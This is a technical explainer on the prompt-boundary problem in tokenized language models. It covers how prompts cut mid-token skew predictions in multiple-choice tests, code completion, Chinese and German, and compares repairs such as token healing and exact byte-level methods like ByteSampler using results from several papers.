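The model has learned the tokenized data correctly, and its predictions are wrong only if we read them as predictions about letters. More training data would bring an imperfect model closer to the same wrong answers. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos et al., 2024) notes that BPE produces the same tokens in this example. Both papers also report experiments with transformers trained on text in which each letter depends on the previous three, and the transformers' predictions showed the same bias.

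### Two definitions

One definition uses the tokenizer. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, say that the problem arises when

encode(prompt + continuation) ≠ encode(prompt) + encode(continuation).

The left side joins the two strings before encoding them, so a token may span the point where the prompt ends. The right side encodes each string separately and then joins the token sequences, which always puts a token boundary at that point. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that the model gives the two sequences different probabilities, which it almost always does.

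One example is the prompt "natural language processin" with the continuation "g", under Llama-3.2-1B. The canonical tokenization of the whole string ends in the single token `_processing`, but the prompt alone ends in two tokens, `_process` and `in`.

| Token sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| encode(prompt + continuation) | 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ |
| encode(prompt) + encode(continuation) | 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

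The second sequence is about 30 million times less likely, although both spell the same text. Most of that factor comes from the improbable tokens `_process` and `in`, which are already in the user's prompt. The continuation depends on the probability of "g" after the prompt, which is 0.002. Given only "natural language", the model predicts the token `_processing` with probability 0.788. The extra letters in the prompt are consistent with that token, so "g" should be at least that likely after them. The model's probability for "g" is too low by a factor of at least about 400.

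Hayase and colleagues give a similar example with OLMo2-1B. After "Hello", the model predicts `_world` with probability 0.03. After "Hello wor", it gives "ld" a probability of 0.0005, so the longer, more specific prompt makes the expected text 60 times less likely. The two most likely next tokens are "l" and a comma, in that order.

Vieira and colleagues define the problem without mentioning the tokenizer. Take two possible continuations that begin with the same text s, one continuing with a and the other with b. By the ordinary rules of probability,

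P(sa | prompt) = P(s | prompt) × P(a | prompt + s),

and the same holds for b. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the shared factor:

P(sa | prompt) / P(sb | prompt) = P(a | prompt + s) / P(b | prompt + s).

Moving the shared text into the prompt should therefore leave the relative probability of the two continuations unchanged. If it does not, the model has the prompt-boundary problem. In the proverb, s is the space, a is "one" and b is "ills". The continuation "one" is far more likely than "ills" before the move but less likely after it.

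The first definition requires only a tokenizer, which makes it useful for counting the places in a text that are at risk. The second tests whether the model's choice between continuations has actually changed. If a forced boundary made all the relevant continuations less likely by the same factor, their ranking would not change.

### Trailing spaces in multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests come close to that harmless case. Many end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the labels A, B, C and D as the next token. Some evaluations put a space after the colon and look up the label without a space, while others omit it and look up the label with a leading space.

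*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two conventions on 15 models. On MMLU, attaching the space to the label raised accuracy for every model, but only by 0.1 to 2.5 points. The gains are probably small because a trailing space makes all four labels less probable, and accuracy depends only on which label is most probable.

Even a small change in accuracy can change which model ranks first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% when the space is in the prompt, but Qwen leads by 83.2% to 82.6% when the space is attached to the label. On HellaSwag, attaching the space to the label raises Qwen's accuracy by more than 11 points. This change also makes models' confidence more reliable in most cases. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU falls from 7.4 to 1.7 points.

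Numbered options serve as a check because the Llama 3.1 tokenizer never merges a space with a digit. When the labels are 1 to 4, both conventions give the same tokens and the same accuracy, 62.21%.

### Code completion

The problem is likely to arise in code editors because programmers often stop typing in the middle of a word. In *Character Prefix Conditioning*, a post for the code editor Cursor, Jackson (2025) notes that simply tokenizing what the user has typed gives wrong results unless the cursor is on a token boundary.

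*Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (Athiwaratkun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to complete a Python function that returns the three largest numbers in a list. The prompt ended in `re`, the start of `return`, but the model treated `re` as a variable name and wrote `re = []`.

They list several less obvious cases:

- **Punctuation.** The prompt `if (x==1)` looks complete, but `):` is often a single token, so a colon becomes less likely after the bracket.
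- **Indentation.** Tokenizers often attach the last space of an indent to the next word, as in `_return`. An editor that has already inserted the whole indent has used up that space.
- **Runs of spaces.** A long indent may be one token. If the prompt stops halfway through it, the model has difficulty adding the remaining spaces.

Athiwaratkun and colleagues measured the damage by having models complete the beginning of a correct solution, then running the resulting program. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of programs that worked when the prompt ended at a safe point. The second is the percentage that worked when it ended inside a word or a group of punctuation marks.

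| Model | Programming language | Cut inside a word | Cut inside punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | Python | 53.4 → 30.3 | 58.3 → 45.1 |
| | Java | 51.4 → 25.4 | 49.3 → 31.8 |
| | JavaScript | 51.1 → 30.7 | 46.2 → 24.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | Python | 25.8 → 13.5 | 31.5 → 22.1 |
| | Java | 19.7 → 10.8 | 24.2 → 11.9 |
| | JavaScript | 26.7 → 17.5 | 28.0 → 14.9 |

The models succeeded a third to a half less often when prompts ended inside a word, even though those prompts contained slightly more of the correct solution. Both models date from 2023, but the newer models that Xu and colleagues tested have the same weakness.

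### Why ordinary English chat mostly escapes

Pretokenization prevents the prompt-boundary problem for most English prompts, because a word's token can begin with a space but not end with one. As Xu and colleagues point out, a prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space therefore ends on a token boundary.

Chat templates also protect against the prompt-boundary problem, because no ordinary token can span the special tokens between the user's message and the answer. This applies in any language, so someone chatting in Chinese should be largely safe too. The risk remains when the model directly continues existing text.

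A prefilled answer is one such use, even in a chat. The developer writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* says that a prefill such as "As an AI assistant, I " causes an error because it ends with a space. The page doesn't explain why, but the prompt-boundary problem is a plausible reason. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards no longer accept prefilled answers.

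Hayase and colleagues also mention constrained generation, in which a program forces the output to follow a fixed format. If the program inserts fixed text and then lets the model continue, every insertion creates a new boundary.

Even an English prompt that ends in a full stop may stop partway through a token, because DeepSeek-V3's tokenizer has tokens that combine punctuation with a line break. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) warns of this for prompts without a final line break, especially those that contain worked examples. DeepSeek split these combined tokens at random during training.

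Ending a prompt at a word boundary would offer even less protection with tokenizers whose tokens can span several words, such as those in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026). If "of the" were a single token, ending a prompt with "of" would make the model less likely to continue with "the".

### How often a complete word ends inside a token

Spaces don't protect prompts in some other languages as they do in English. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so one token can cover several words. For example, 是一个 ("is a") is a single token for Qwen3, and a prompt that ends after 是 ("is") stops partway through it. German joins words into compounds, and token boundaries often don't match the joins. *Eigelb* ("egg yolk") consists of *Ei* and *gelb*, but one tokenizer splits it into `_E`, `igel` and `b`.

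Xu and colleagues define the misalignment rate as the percentage of word boundaries that fall inside a token. For code, they use the right edge of each punctuation mark instead. They measured the rate on 1,000 entries each from the Chinese and German Wikipedias and on 200 code snippets in each of six programming languages.

| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Code, lowest to highest language |
|---|---|---|---|
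| Qwen 3 | 20.0% | 6.5% | 52.5–68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4% | 4.4% | 50.1–63.6% |
| Hunyuan | 24.9% | 37.2% | 51.3–66.3% |
| Llama 3 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 52.5–68.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 52.5–68.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 18.1% | 5.5% | 51.0–65.7% |
| Gemma | 14.1% | 3.4% | 16.2–32.8% |

Between 14% and 25% of Chinese word boundaries are therefore unsafe places to end a prompt. In code, the rate is above 50% for every tokenizer except Gemma's. The paper's text gives Gemma's rate for code as 16.98%, but that figure is for Ruby alone.

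A larger Chinese vocabulary does not reliably raise or lower the rate. Llama 3 has 4,301 Chinese tokens and Hunyuan has 45,131, yet their rates are almost the same.

The high German rates for Llama 3 and Hunyuan are doubtful. In the experiment described next, Xu and colleagues collected every misaligned boundary from a set of German sentences and found 513 with Llama's tokenizer, 491 with OLMo 2's and 534 with Gemma's. If Llama's rate were more than four times OLMo 2's, its count should have been far higher. The experiment used different sentences from the Wikipedia measurement, but that is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy.

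### Asking a model to repeat a sentence

To measure the effect on predictions, Xu and colleagues needed prompts with only one correct continuation. They gave the model a complete sentence or piece of code, asked it to repeat the text, and supplied the beginning of the repetition, so the model only had to copy the rest.

Each test compares two versions of the prompt. The word-aligned version stops at the end of a word or punctuation mark, partway through a token. The token-aligned version stops slightly earlier, where that token begins. The word-aligned version contains more of the answer, so it should be easier.

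The Chinese and German sentences came from FLORES, and the code came from 300 Python problems. The model generated three tokens, choosing the most likely one each time, and its answer counted as correct if it completed the interrupted token. The last column shows how many times lower the probability of the correct next token was in the word-aligned version. These ratios are calculated from the reported log-probabilities, assuming natural logarithms.

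| Text | Model | Token-aligned accuracy | Word-aligned accuracy | Loss in points | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen3-32B | 93.9% | 15.4% | 78.6 | 1,800 times |
| | Hunyuan-4B | 94.0% | 16.4% | 77.6 | 1,100 times |
| German | Qwen3-32B | 89.5% | 16.4% | 73.0 | 740 times |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.4% | 27.1% | 61.3 | 65 times |
| | OLMo2-7B | 85.2% | 22.4% | 62.8 | 38 times |
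| | Gemma-3-4B | 96.6% | 17.8% | 78.8 | 480 times |
| | Mistral Nemo | 89.0% | 17.8% | 71.2 | 63 times |
| Code | Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 83.4 | 1,900 times |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 5.2% | 94.0 | 930 times |
| | OLMo2-7B | 99.3% | 6.7% | 92.6 | 940 times |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 99.6% | 4.0% | 95.6 | 10 times |
| | Mistral Nemo | 99.8% | 5.0% | 94.8 | 1,000 times |

Accuracy falls by 61 to 96 points on a task that the models otherwise do well. For Qwen3-32B on code, Xu and colleagues report a loss of 87.6 points in their main table, but subtracting the two accuracies gives 83.4, the figure in another of their tables.

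Their statements about probability are less reliable. In different places, they put the drop at two, three and four orders of magnitude, but four of the twelve results show a drop of less than two. They describe the Chinese result for Qwen3-32B as four orders of magnitude. The difference in log-probability is 7.49, which is a factor of about 1,800 if the logarithms are natural, or a little over three orders of magnitude.

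A model can lose a lot of accuracy from a relatively small drop in probability. On code, Gemma's probability for the correct token falls only about tenfold, the smallest drop in the table, yet its accuracy falls the most. Because the model always picks the most likely token, a tenfold drop causes an error whenever it leaves another token more likely than the correct one. With random sampling, Gemma would probably give the right continuation more often than its 4% accuracy suggests.

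Some errors are more harmful than others. In one Chinese example, the model leaves out 一个 ("a"), so the output is not an exact copy, but the meaning hardly changes. Errors in code are usually more serious. The model may drop one of the two underscores before `init` or put a space where `.append` needs a dot.

The test includes only prompts that cut a token short, so it measures how bad the problem is when it occurs, not how often it occurs. The misalignment rates can be used to estimate the overall effect roughly. If about 20% of Chinese word boundaries are unsafe for Qwen3 and stopping at one lowers accuracy by 79 points, then stopping at a random word boundary lowers accuracy by about 16 points on average.

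### Does the result depend on copying?

Repeating a sentence is an artificial task, so Xu and colleagues also tested translation from English into Chinese or German and code completion from a written description. They used the same cut points but did not show the model the answer. Accuracy fell by 31 to 71 points. These losses are smaller than in the repetition task mainly because token-aligned accuracy was lower. It was lower because a translation can continue correctly in several ways.

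The table gives Qwen3-32B's accuracy when it can copy the answer and when it can't. Comparing the two experiments shows how strongly the forced boundary affects the model.

| Text | Token-aligned: answer shown | Token-aligned: not shown | Word-aligned: answer shown | Word-aligned: not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9% | 51.0% | 15.4% | 16.0% |
| German | 89.5% | 55.6% | 16.4% | 15.4% |
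| Code | 88.5% | 71.0% | 5.1% | 5.2% |

Including the answer in the prompt raises accuracy by 17 to 43 points when the prompt is token-aligned, but makes almost no difference when it is word-aligned. In the word-aligned case, the model still fails to produce the correct continuation because doing so would require a token sequence that almost never appeared in its training data.

### Larger models do no better

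Xu and colleagues compared models of different sizes within several families and found that larger models lost at least as much accuracy and probability as smaller ones. In the tests of understanding, by contrast, larger Qwen3 models handled questions in non-canonical tokens somewhat better. But the tasks differ, since understanding an odd split means recovering a word from its pieces, while continuing a cut-off token means writing a sequence that the model's training data excluded.

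Their hypothesis is that larger models have learned more thoroughly which token sequences the tokenizer produces. After `_process` and `in`, a larger model would give "g" a lower probability than a smaller one would, because the tokenizer never produces that sequence. This fits the example with the letters A and B, where a perfectly trained model has the full bias. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) provides some indirect support. It finds that models give a string significantly more probability when it is a single token than when it is split, and that this effect grows during training. Most of its experiments used small English models.

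The hypothesis is untested, and part of the pattern could have a simpler cause. A larger model may score higher on token-aligned prompts while still scoring near the bottom on word-aligned ones. Its score would then drop more between the two, even if the forced boundary affected it no more than it affected a smaller model. The main results also cover a limited range of model sizes, up to 32 billion parameters.

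Training on varied tokenizations might help, because the model would sometimes see a colon and two slashes as separate tokens. Lundberg and Ribeiro expect such training to reduce the bias but not remove it, since the model would still favour the standard split. Xu and colleagues say that its value for this problem is unknown and that it would make encoding less efficient. They recommend keeping the usual deterministic tokenization in training and correcting the boundary when the model generates text.

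## How does token healing repair a prompt boundary, and when is an exact method needed?

Token healing and exact methods repair a forced boundary by letting the model choose the end of the prompt again, possibly with a token that runs past it. Token healing takes little compute because it reconsiders only the last token. Exact methods consider all the tokens that could span the end of the prompt and weight them by their probability.

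### Token healing in four steps

Lundberg and Ribeiro explain token healing in Guidance's *The Art of Prompt Design*, part of the documentation for a library that controls how language models generate text. The algorithm is short:

1. Encode the prompt.
2. Remove the last token and store its text, s.
3. Generate one token, allowing only tokens that begin with s.
4. Continue generating as usual.

A program enforces the constraint in step 3 by setting the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

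In their web-link example, the prompt ends in `<a href="http:`, and StableLM breaks the link by adding a space. With token healing, the steps go as follows:

1. The encoded prompt has nine tokens. The last two are `http` (number 2413) and `:` (27).
2. The program removes `:` and stores the colon.
3. The vocabulary has 34 tokens that begin with a colon, including `:`, `::` and `://` (1358). After `http`, the model picks `://`.
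4. The model continues from there and writes `http://man7now.com/announce/`.

Token healing removes the false evidence against a longer token but does not force the model to choose one, because the lone colon is still one of the 34 options.

Token healing also helps with the shorter prompt, which ended in `http`. The program removes `http` and lets the model choose between `http` and `https`. Four of ten sampled links then began with `https`, compared with none of five without token healing. Another prompt contains the text `["like this"]` and ends with a second opening bracket. Without token healing, StableLM left out the quotation mark that should follow, because a single token covers the space, the bracket and the mark. With token healing, the model included the mark.

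Token healing needs access to the model's next-token probabilities before the model picks a token. Anyone who runs an open model has that access, but customers of a service that only exchanges text do not, so the provider would have to add token healing. Guidance applies it by default to models that run through Transformers, Hugging Face's library for open models. Users without token healing can end their prompts with a token that no longer token extends, such as the marker that opens a chat model's answer. Lundberg and Ribeiro call this restriction a severe limitation.

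### When the last token is not the problem

GPT-2 encodes "Hello, worl" as `Hello`, a comma, `_wor` and `l`. According to Vieira and colleagues, the most likely continuation is "Hello, worlwide", a misspelling of "worldwide". Token healing removes `l` and requires the next token to begin with "l". The most likely such token after `_wor` is `l` itself, which restores the original tokens. The right token, `_world`, starts at the same position as `_wor`, which token healing never removes.

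*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, by Phan and colleagues, describes a different failure. Their example tokenizer encodes "yummy" as `yum` and `my`, but "yummyum" as `yum`, `m` and `yum`. Token healing removes `my` and then allows only tokens that begin with "my". This rules out the shorter token `m`, so the model can't reach the canonical tokenization of "yummyum".

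The table applies both tests to examples from this section and the last.

| Prompt ends in | Last tokens of the prompt | Canonical tokens of the full text | Can token healing reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `http:` | `http`, `:` | `http`, `://` | Yes |
| "Hello wor" (OLMo 2) | `Hello`, `_wor` | `Hello`, `_world` | Yes |
| "Hello, worl" (GPT-2) | `_wor`, `l` | `_world` | No |
| "natural language processin" (Llama 3.2) | `_process`, `in` | `_processing` | No |
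| "yummy", followed by "um" | `yum`, `my` | `yum`, `m`, `yum` | No |

The German word *Eigelb* has the canonical tokens `_E`, `igel` and `b`. If a prompt ends in *Ei*, whether token healing can recover these tokens depends on how the tokenizer encodes *Ei* alone. If it produces `_E` and `i`, token healing can replace `i` with `igel`. If it produces a single token, token healing can only replace it with a token that begins with the whole of *Ei*, which rules out `_E`.

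### Removing more tokens

One extension of token healing is to remove several tokens and let the model regenerate their text. Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024) and Athiwaratkun and colleagues proposed methods of this kind. Athiwaratkun and colleagues call their version token alignment. It lets the model use several tokens to reproduce the removed text, as long as each one matches it.

Hayase and colleagues tested token alignment on 100,000 English and 100,000 Chinese documents. They cut each document at a random character and checked whether the model predicted the next character correctly. "Extra tokens" means the average number of additional tokens the model has to process. The last row shows ByteSampler, their own exact method.

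| Tokens removed | English accuracy (OLMo2-1B) | Extra tokens | Chinese accuracy (Qwen3-1.7B) | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 0 | 32.8% | 0 |
| 1 (token healing) | 71.6% | 0.43 | 49.2% | 1.82 |
| 2 | 76.3% | 0.53 | 49.6% | 2.98 |
| 4 | 75.4% | 1.08 | 49.0% | 5.30 |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 1.72 | 52.7% | 1.60 |

Removing one token gives most of the gain. Removing a second helps in English, but removing four is slightly worse than removing two in both languages. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the model often regenerates the removed text in non-canonical tokens, which harm its predictions.

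The invented probabilities for `_cat` from the discussion of sampling show how this can happen. Suppose the program has removed the text `_cat` and the model has to write it again. At the first step, the lone space has a probability of 0.010 and `_cat` has 0.009, so a program that always takes the most likely allowed token picks the space and then `cat`. But `[_, cat]` has only 2% of the string's probability, while `[_cat]` has 91%. Removing more text creates more chances for this mistake.

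### Conditioning on the text

Without a prompt, the model defines a distribution over complete token sequences Y. The user supplies a string x, so the correct distribution is conditioned on the decoded text of Y beginning with x. Ordinary prompting instead conditions on Y beginning with the tokens encode(x), which excludes many token sequences whose decoded text also begins with x.

Let π(x) be the probability that the decoded text begins with x. By the definition of conditional probability, a complete sequence v then has the probability

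P(Y = v | decode(Y) begins with x) = p(v) / π(x)

if its decoded text begins with x, and zero otherwise. Vieira and colleagues treat this as the correct meaning of a text prompt. It can't produce the prompt-boundary problem, because π follows the ordinary rules of probability: moving the shared start of two continuations into the prompt leaves their relative probability unchanged.

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to draw from this distribution. A program generates complete texts without a prompt until one begins with x, and keeps that one. On average this takes 1/π(x) attempts, and each word added to x multiplies that number. Llama-3.2-1B gives "natural language processing" a probability of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ as an opening, so a program would need roughly 21 million texts to find one that begins with "natural language processin".

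### The covering

The covering of x makes it possible to skip the rejected texts. It is the set of token sequences that spell out x and may run past its end only within their last token. In symbols, a sequence v₁, …, vₘ belongs to the covering if

- decode(v₁, …, vₘ₋₁) is a prefix of x but shorter than x, and
- x is a prefix of decode(v₁, …, vₘ).

Every token sequence whose text begins with x starts with exactly one member of the covering, namely the tokens up to and including the one that reaches the end of x. The probability of the prompt is therefore a finite sum:

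π(x) = Σ p(v), over all v in the covering of x,

where p(v) is the product of the next-token probabilities in v. To continue a prompt correctly, a program picks a member of the covering with probability p(v)/π(x) and lets the model generate from there as usual. This gives the same distribution as rejection sampling without discarding any text.

The next character follows from two coverings. The probability that the character c comes after x is

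π(xc) / π(x).

In the example with the letters A and B, suppose the text begins with A, and B follows A 30% of the time. The tokenizer uses the token `A` only when B comes next, so the covering of "A" contains `[A]` with probability 0.3 and `[AA]` with probability 0.7, and π(A) = 1. In the covering of "AB", only `[A, B]` has nonzero probability, which is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Dividing this by π(A) gives the true value of 30%, whereas ordinary prompting gives 100%. In their transformer experiment with three-letter contexts, Phan and colleagues accurately recovered the original probabilities with their version of this calculation.

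In GPT-2, the covering of "Hello, worl" has 36,608 members, but the sequence `Hello`, comma, `_world` has 98.2% of the total probability. The same sequence with `_worldwide` in place of `_world` has 0.7%, so "d" follows "Hello, worl" with a probability of at least 98.9%. The most likely member that ends exactly at the "l" ranks seventh and has 0.0018%. Ordinary prompting makes the model continue from the tokenizer's own encoding of the prompt, which also ends at the "l" and so has at most 0.0018% of the probability.

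Token healing samples only from the members of the covering that match the encoded prompt in every token but the last. For "Hello, worl", these members begin with `Hello`, comma, `_wor`. None of the six most likely members of the covering begins this way, and those six together have 99.996% of the probability. Token healing works well when the members it keeps include the likely sequences, as they evidently do for `http:`.

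The full covering of an ordinary prompt is far too large to enumerate, because its size can grow exponentially with the length of the text. It also includes every complete tokenization of the prompt, so summing over it is at least as hard as computing the marginal probability of a string. Practical methods keep only the most likely members or only the canonical ones.

### Keeping the likeliest sequences

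Vieira and colleagues use the same beam search that produced their estimates of the marginal probability. It reads the prompt one character at a time and extends every sequence that still matches. It groups sequences that differ only in an unfinished last token, and after each character it keeps the K groups with the highest total probability. The running time is proportional to the prompt length, to K and to the vocabulary size.

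Vieira and colleagues measured the error as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the next-byte distribution for each K and the distribution for K = 128. This distance is zero when the two distributions are identical. The speeds are in bytes per second on one graphics processor.

| K | Llama-3.2-1B: error | Speed | Llama-3.1-8B: error | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00025 | 115 | 0.00016 | 36 |
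| 8 | 0.00004 | 65 | 0.00004 | 27 |
| 32 | 0.00004 | 21 | 0.00003 | 11 |
| 128 | reference | 5 | reference | 3 |

Beyond K = 8, the search gets much slower but hardly more accurate. The reference, K = 128, is also an approximation, so the error does not include any sequences that it misses.

A beam search can also fail completely if none of the sequences it has kept matches the next character. In a test by Hayase and colleagues on 10,000 100-byte text openings, the search failed this way on 25.6% with K = 1 and 1.5% with K = 3. Increasing K to 128 reduced the rate only to 1.4%.

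In the same test, with K = 3 or more, beam search and ByteSampler had the same average loss to three decimal places, even though beam search includes non-canonical sequences and ByteSampler excludes them. Non-canonical tokenizations therefore contributed almost nothing on these documents, which came from OLMo 2's training data. This contrasts with the gain of 0.12 bits per byte on WikiText and supports the suspicion that WikiText's unusual format explains that gain.

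### Keeping the canonical sequences

Phan and colleagues assume that the model assigns zero probability to non-canonical sequences. This makes the covering manageable, because only its canonical members need to be considered. If the last token of a member begins at some position in the prompt, the tokens before it must be the tokenizer's own encoding of the text up to that position. The program therefore checks only one sequence of preceding tokens for each position.

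Applied to "Hello, worl" in GPT-2, the search works backward from the end:

| The last token must begin with | The tokens before it encode |
|---|---|
| "l" | "Hello, wor" |
| "rl" | "Hello, wo" |
| "orl" | "Hello, w" |
| "worl" | "Hello, " with the trailing space |
| "worl" with a space in front | "Hello," |

For each row, the program looks up all tokens that begin with the required text and discards any combination that the tokenizer would not produce. For example, a lone space followed by `world` is not canonical because the tokenizer would use `_world`, which is in the last row. One run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible last tokens in a row, so the number of runs depends on the number of rows, not the thousands of combinations.

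The program does not need to repeat the search for every new byte. The canonical covering of x followed by the byte a has two parts:

- members of the old covering whose last token already continues with a, and
- the tokenizer's encoding of x, followed by any token that begins with a.

The probabilities for the first part come from the old covering, and those for the second come from one more model prediction. Generating text byte by byte still takes more model runs than generating it token by token, because most tokens contain several bytes. Phan and colleagues also say their implementation uses a lot of memory.

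ByteSampler keeps canonical sequences too, but stores them as a tree. In BPE, a sequence is canonical exactly when each pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so the program can check a new token against the previous one alone. BPE also needs to look ahead only a limited distance to determine the next token, so all sequences in the tree share the same tokens until shortly before the end of the prompt, where they branch.

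The branches can have many endings. If the prompt ends in a space, for instance, tens of thousands of tokens may begin with that space. The model scores all of them in one run because they follow the same earlier tokens. ByteSampler then picks an ending in proportion to its probability, and the model continues in ordinary tokens.

### Different tokenizers, different costs

The method of Phan and colleagues works with SentencePiece-style tokenizers, which Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Yi use. ByteSampler works with byte-level BPE tokenizers in Hugging Face's format, including those of Llama 3 and 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to Hayase and colleagues, neither method supports the tokenizers of Gemma or Kimi K2.

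Pretokenization causes the split. Phan and colleagues assume that if a sequence is canonical, its beginning is canonical too. This is not true of OLMo 2, whose tokenizer encodes two spaces as a single token, but two spaces followed by the digit 0 as three tokens, one for each character. A program that had discarded the two single-space tokens before the digit arrived could not produce the canonical sequence. ByteSampler keeps both encodings of the spaces until the following text shows which one is canonical.

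To compare overhead, Hayase and colleagues took 10,000 random 100-character passages from OLMo 2's training data. About 80% of such passages end inside a word, and the average passage has 23.5 tokens. The table gives the average number of additional tokens the model has to process.

| Method | Sequences included | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full covering | All | 2.12 × 10³⁰ |
| Phan and colleagues | Canonical | 49.47 |
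| Phan and colleagues, reusing shared beginnings | Canonical | 2.09 |
| ByteSampler | Canonical | 0.72 |

Repairing the end of a prompt with ByteSampler adds very little time. With Llama-3.1-8B, generating a 512-byte continuation of a 636-byte prompt took 2.84 seconds with the repair and 2.85 seconds without it. Generating the whole continuation byte by byte took 13.7 seconds. Byte-by-byte generation is necessary only when a program needs probabilities for every byte. A user who just wants a good continuation can return to ordinary tokens after the first step.

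Byte probabilities are also useful for combining models with different vocabularies, whose token predictions can't be averaged. Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte predictions of three small models, and the combination beat the best single model on five of seven tasks. Backtracking methods are of little help here because they don't readily give the probability of a particular next character.

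### What "exact" leaves out

Both methods are exact only if the model assigns zero probability to non-canonical sequences. To estimate the error, Hayase and colleagues blocked every non-canonical next token on ordinary documents. This changed the loss by about 0.0004 bits per byte for OLMo2-1B and 0.0003 for OLMo2-7B.

The omission is therefore harmless for most prompts. The measurement is less informative about unusual text, such as the passage about Robert Boulter, where the canonical tokenization has only 2.7% of the probability. An "exact" method would ignore most of that passage's probability. It could still predict the next character well, because different tokenizations of a passage may lead to similar continuations, but the published tests do not isolate such cases.

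If a program uses ByteSampler only to repair the end of the prompt, the model may still generate non-canonical tokens afterwards. Using ByteSampler to generate every byte keeps the whole output canonical, but it does this by blocking tokens one step at a time, which causes the distortion that Vieira and colleagues call warping.

Exact probabilities also leave open whether to select text one byte or one token at a time. The most likely next byte may not be the first byte of the most likely next token, because many less likely tokens can share a first byte. Temperature, which sharpens or flattens a distribution before sampling, also affects bytes and tokens differently. Hayase and colleagues found small advantages for bytes in code completion. Always taking the most likely option gave 82.4% working programs with bytes and 82.0% with tokens, while sampling at a temperature of 0.7 gave 81.0%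 with bytes and 79.0% with tokens.

### Token healing and ByteSampler on the same prompts

Xu and colleagues tested both repairs on Qwen3-32B with their repetition task. As before, only the word-aligned prompts end partway through a token. The last column gives the average number of additional model runs for ByteSampler.

| Text | Token-aligned | Word-aligned, no repair | Word-aligned, token healing | Word-aligned, ByteSampler | Extra runs |
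|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 93.9% | 15.4% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.65 |
| German | 89.5% | 16.4% | 83.2% | 100% | 1.17 |
| Code | 88.5% | 5.1% | 94.1% | 100% | 1.12 |

Token healing removes most of the damage in all three cases. In Chinese and code it beats the token-aligned prompt, because the text it removes still constrains the answer. The token-aligned prompt omits that text, so the model can make more errors.

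Token healing does worst on German, where it fails about one time in six. Xu and colleagues do not analyse these failures, but the example of *Eigelb* suggests that they may occur when the canonical tokens of a full compound begin with a shorter piece than the one token healing removed.

The perfect scores show that ByteSampler can undo the forced boundary, but the repetition task doesn't test whether the probabilities are right when several continuations are plausible, or whether the rest of a long answer improves. It also can't distinguish an exact method from a very good approximation, since both could score 100%. The comparison is not independent, because Hayase, Liu and Smith co-wrote both this study and the ByteSampler paper.

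Code completion provides a test with longer answers. Hayase and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model the instructions for a Python function and a random beginning of its solution, then ran the completed program. Without a repair, 56.5% of the programs worked. Backtracking raised this to between 71.6% and 74.1%, and ByteSampler to 82.4%. (Their table labels all three backtracking results as removing one token, but they presumably correspond to one, two and four.)

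The advantage over token healing was much smaller in an experiment by Phan and colleagues with CodeLlama-7B. The model had to fill a gap in a program, given the code on both sides. In one prompt format, the text before the gap comes last, so the model continues from a point that may lie inside a token.

| Method | Solved with one greedy answer | Solved with ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 45.0% | 66.5% |
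| Token healing and token alignment | 62.7% and 63.0% | 82.9% to 83.8% |
| Exact byte probabilities | 63.9% | 84.3% |

Here the exact method scores about one point higher than simple backtracking. Code after the gap may help the model recover from a bad boundary, but the experiments also used different models and tokenizers, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. A more common prompt format avoids the boundary problem by putting special tokens between the prefix and the answer. In that format, the model solved 84.0% of problems using ordinary tokens and ten samples, almost the same as with the exact method in the other format.

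Exact byte probabilities don't generally improve results on prompts that already end cleanly. Phan and colleagues found nearly identical scores for bytes and tokens on MMLU. CodeLlama-7B's score fell from 32.3% with tokens to 28.7% with bytes on HumanEval, but rose from 40.6% to 42.4% on MBPP, another set of Python problems.

Token healing is a sensible repair when a prompt ends in a stray space or a punctuation mark that starts a longer token. An exact method is better when prompts can stop anywhere in a word, as in a code editor, when the text is in a language such as German, or when a program needs the probability of a particular next character. For a model that ByteSampler supports, a one-time exact repair takes so little time that speed is no reason to prefer token healing, although token healing is easier to implement and works with any tokenizer.

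### Repairing the problem in training

DeepSeek tried to reduce the problem during training by randomly splitting punctuation tokens. It did not report a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the splitting, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

More random token splitting during training could make repairs at generation time less effective. Vieira and colleagues expect models trained on varied tokenizations to spread probability over more sequences, so a beam search would need a larger K. Methods that keep only canonical sequences would discard some sequences that training had deliberately made more likely. DeepSeek-V3 is a mild case because its training used only limited splitting.

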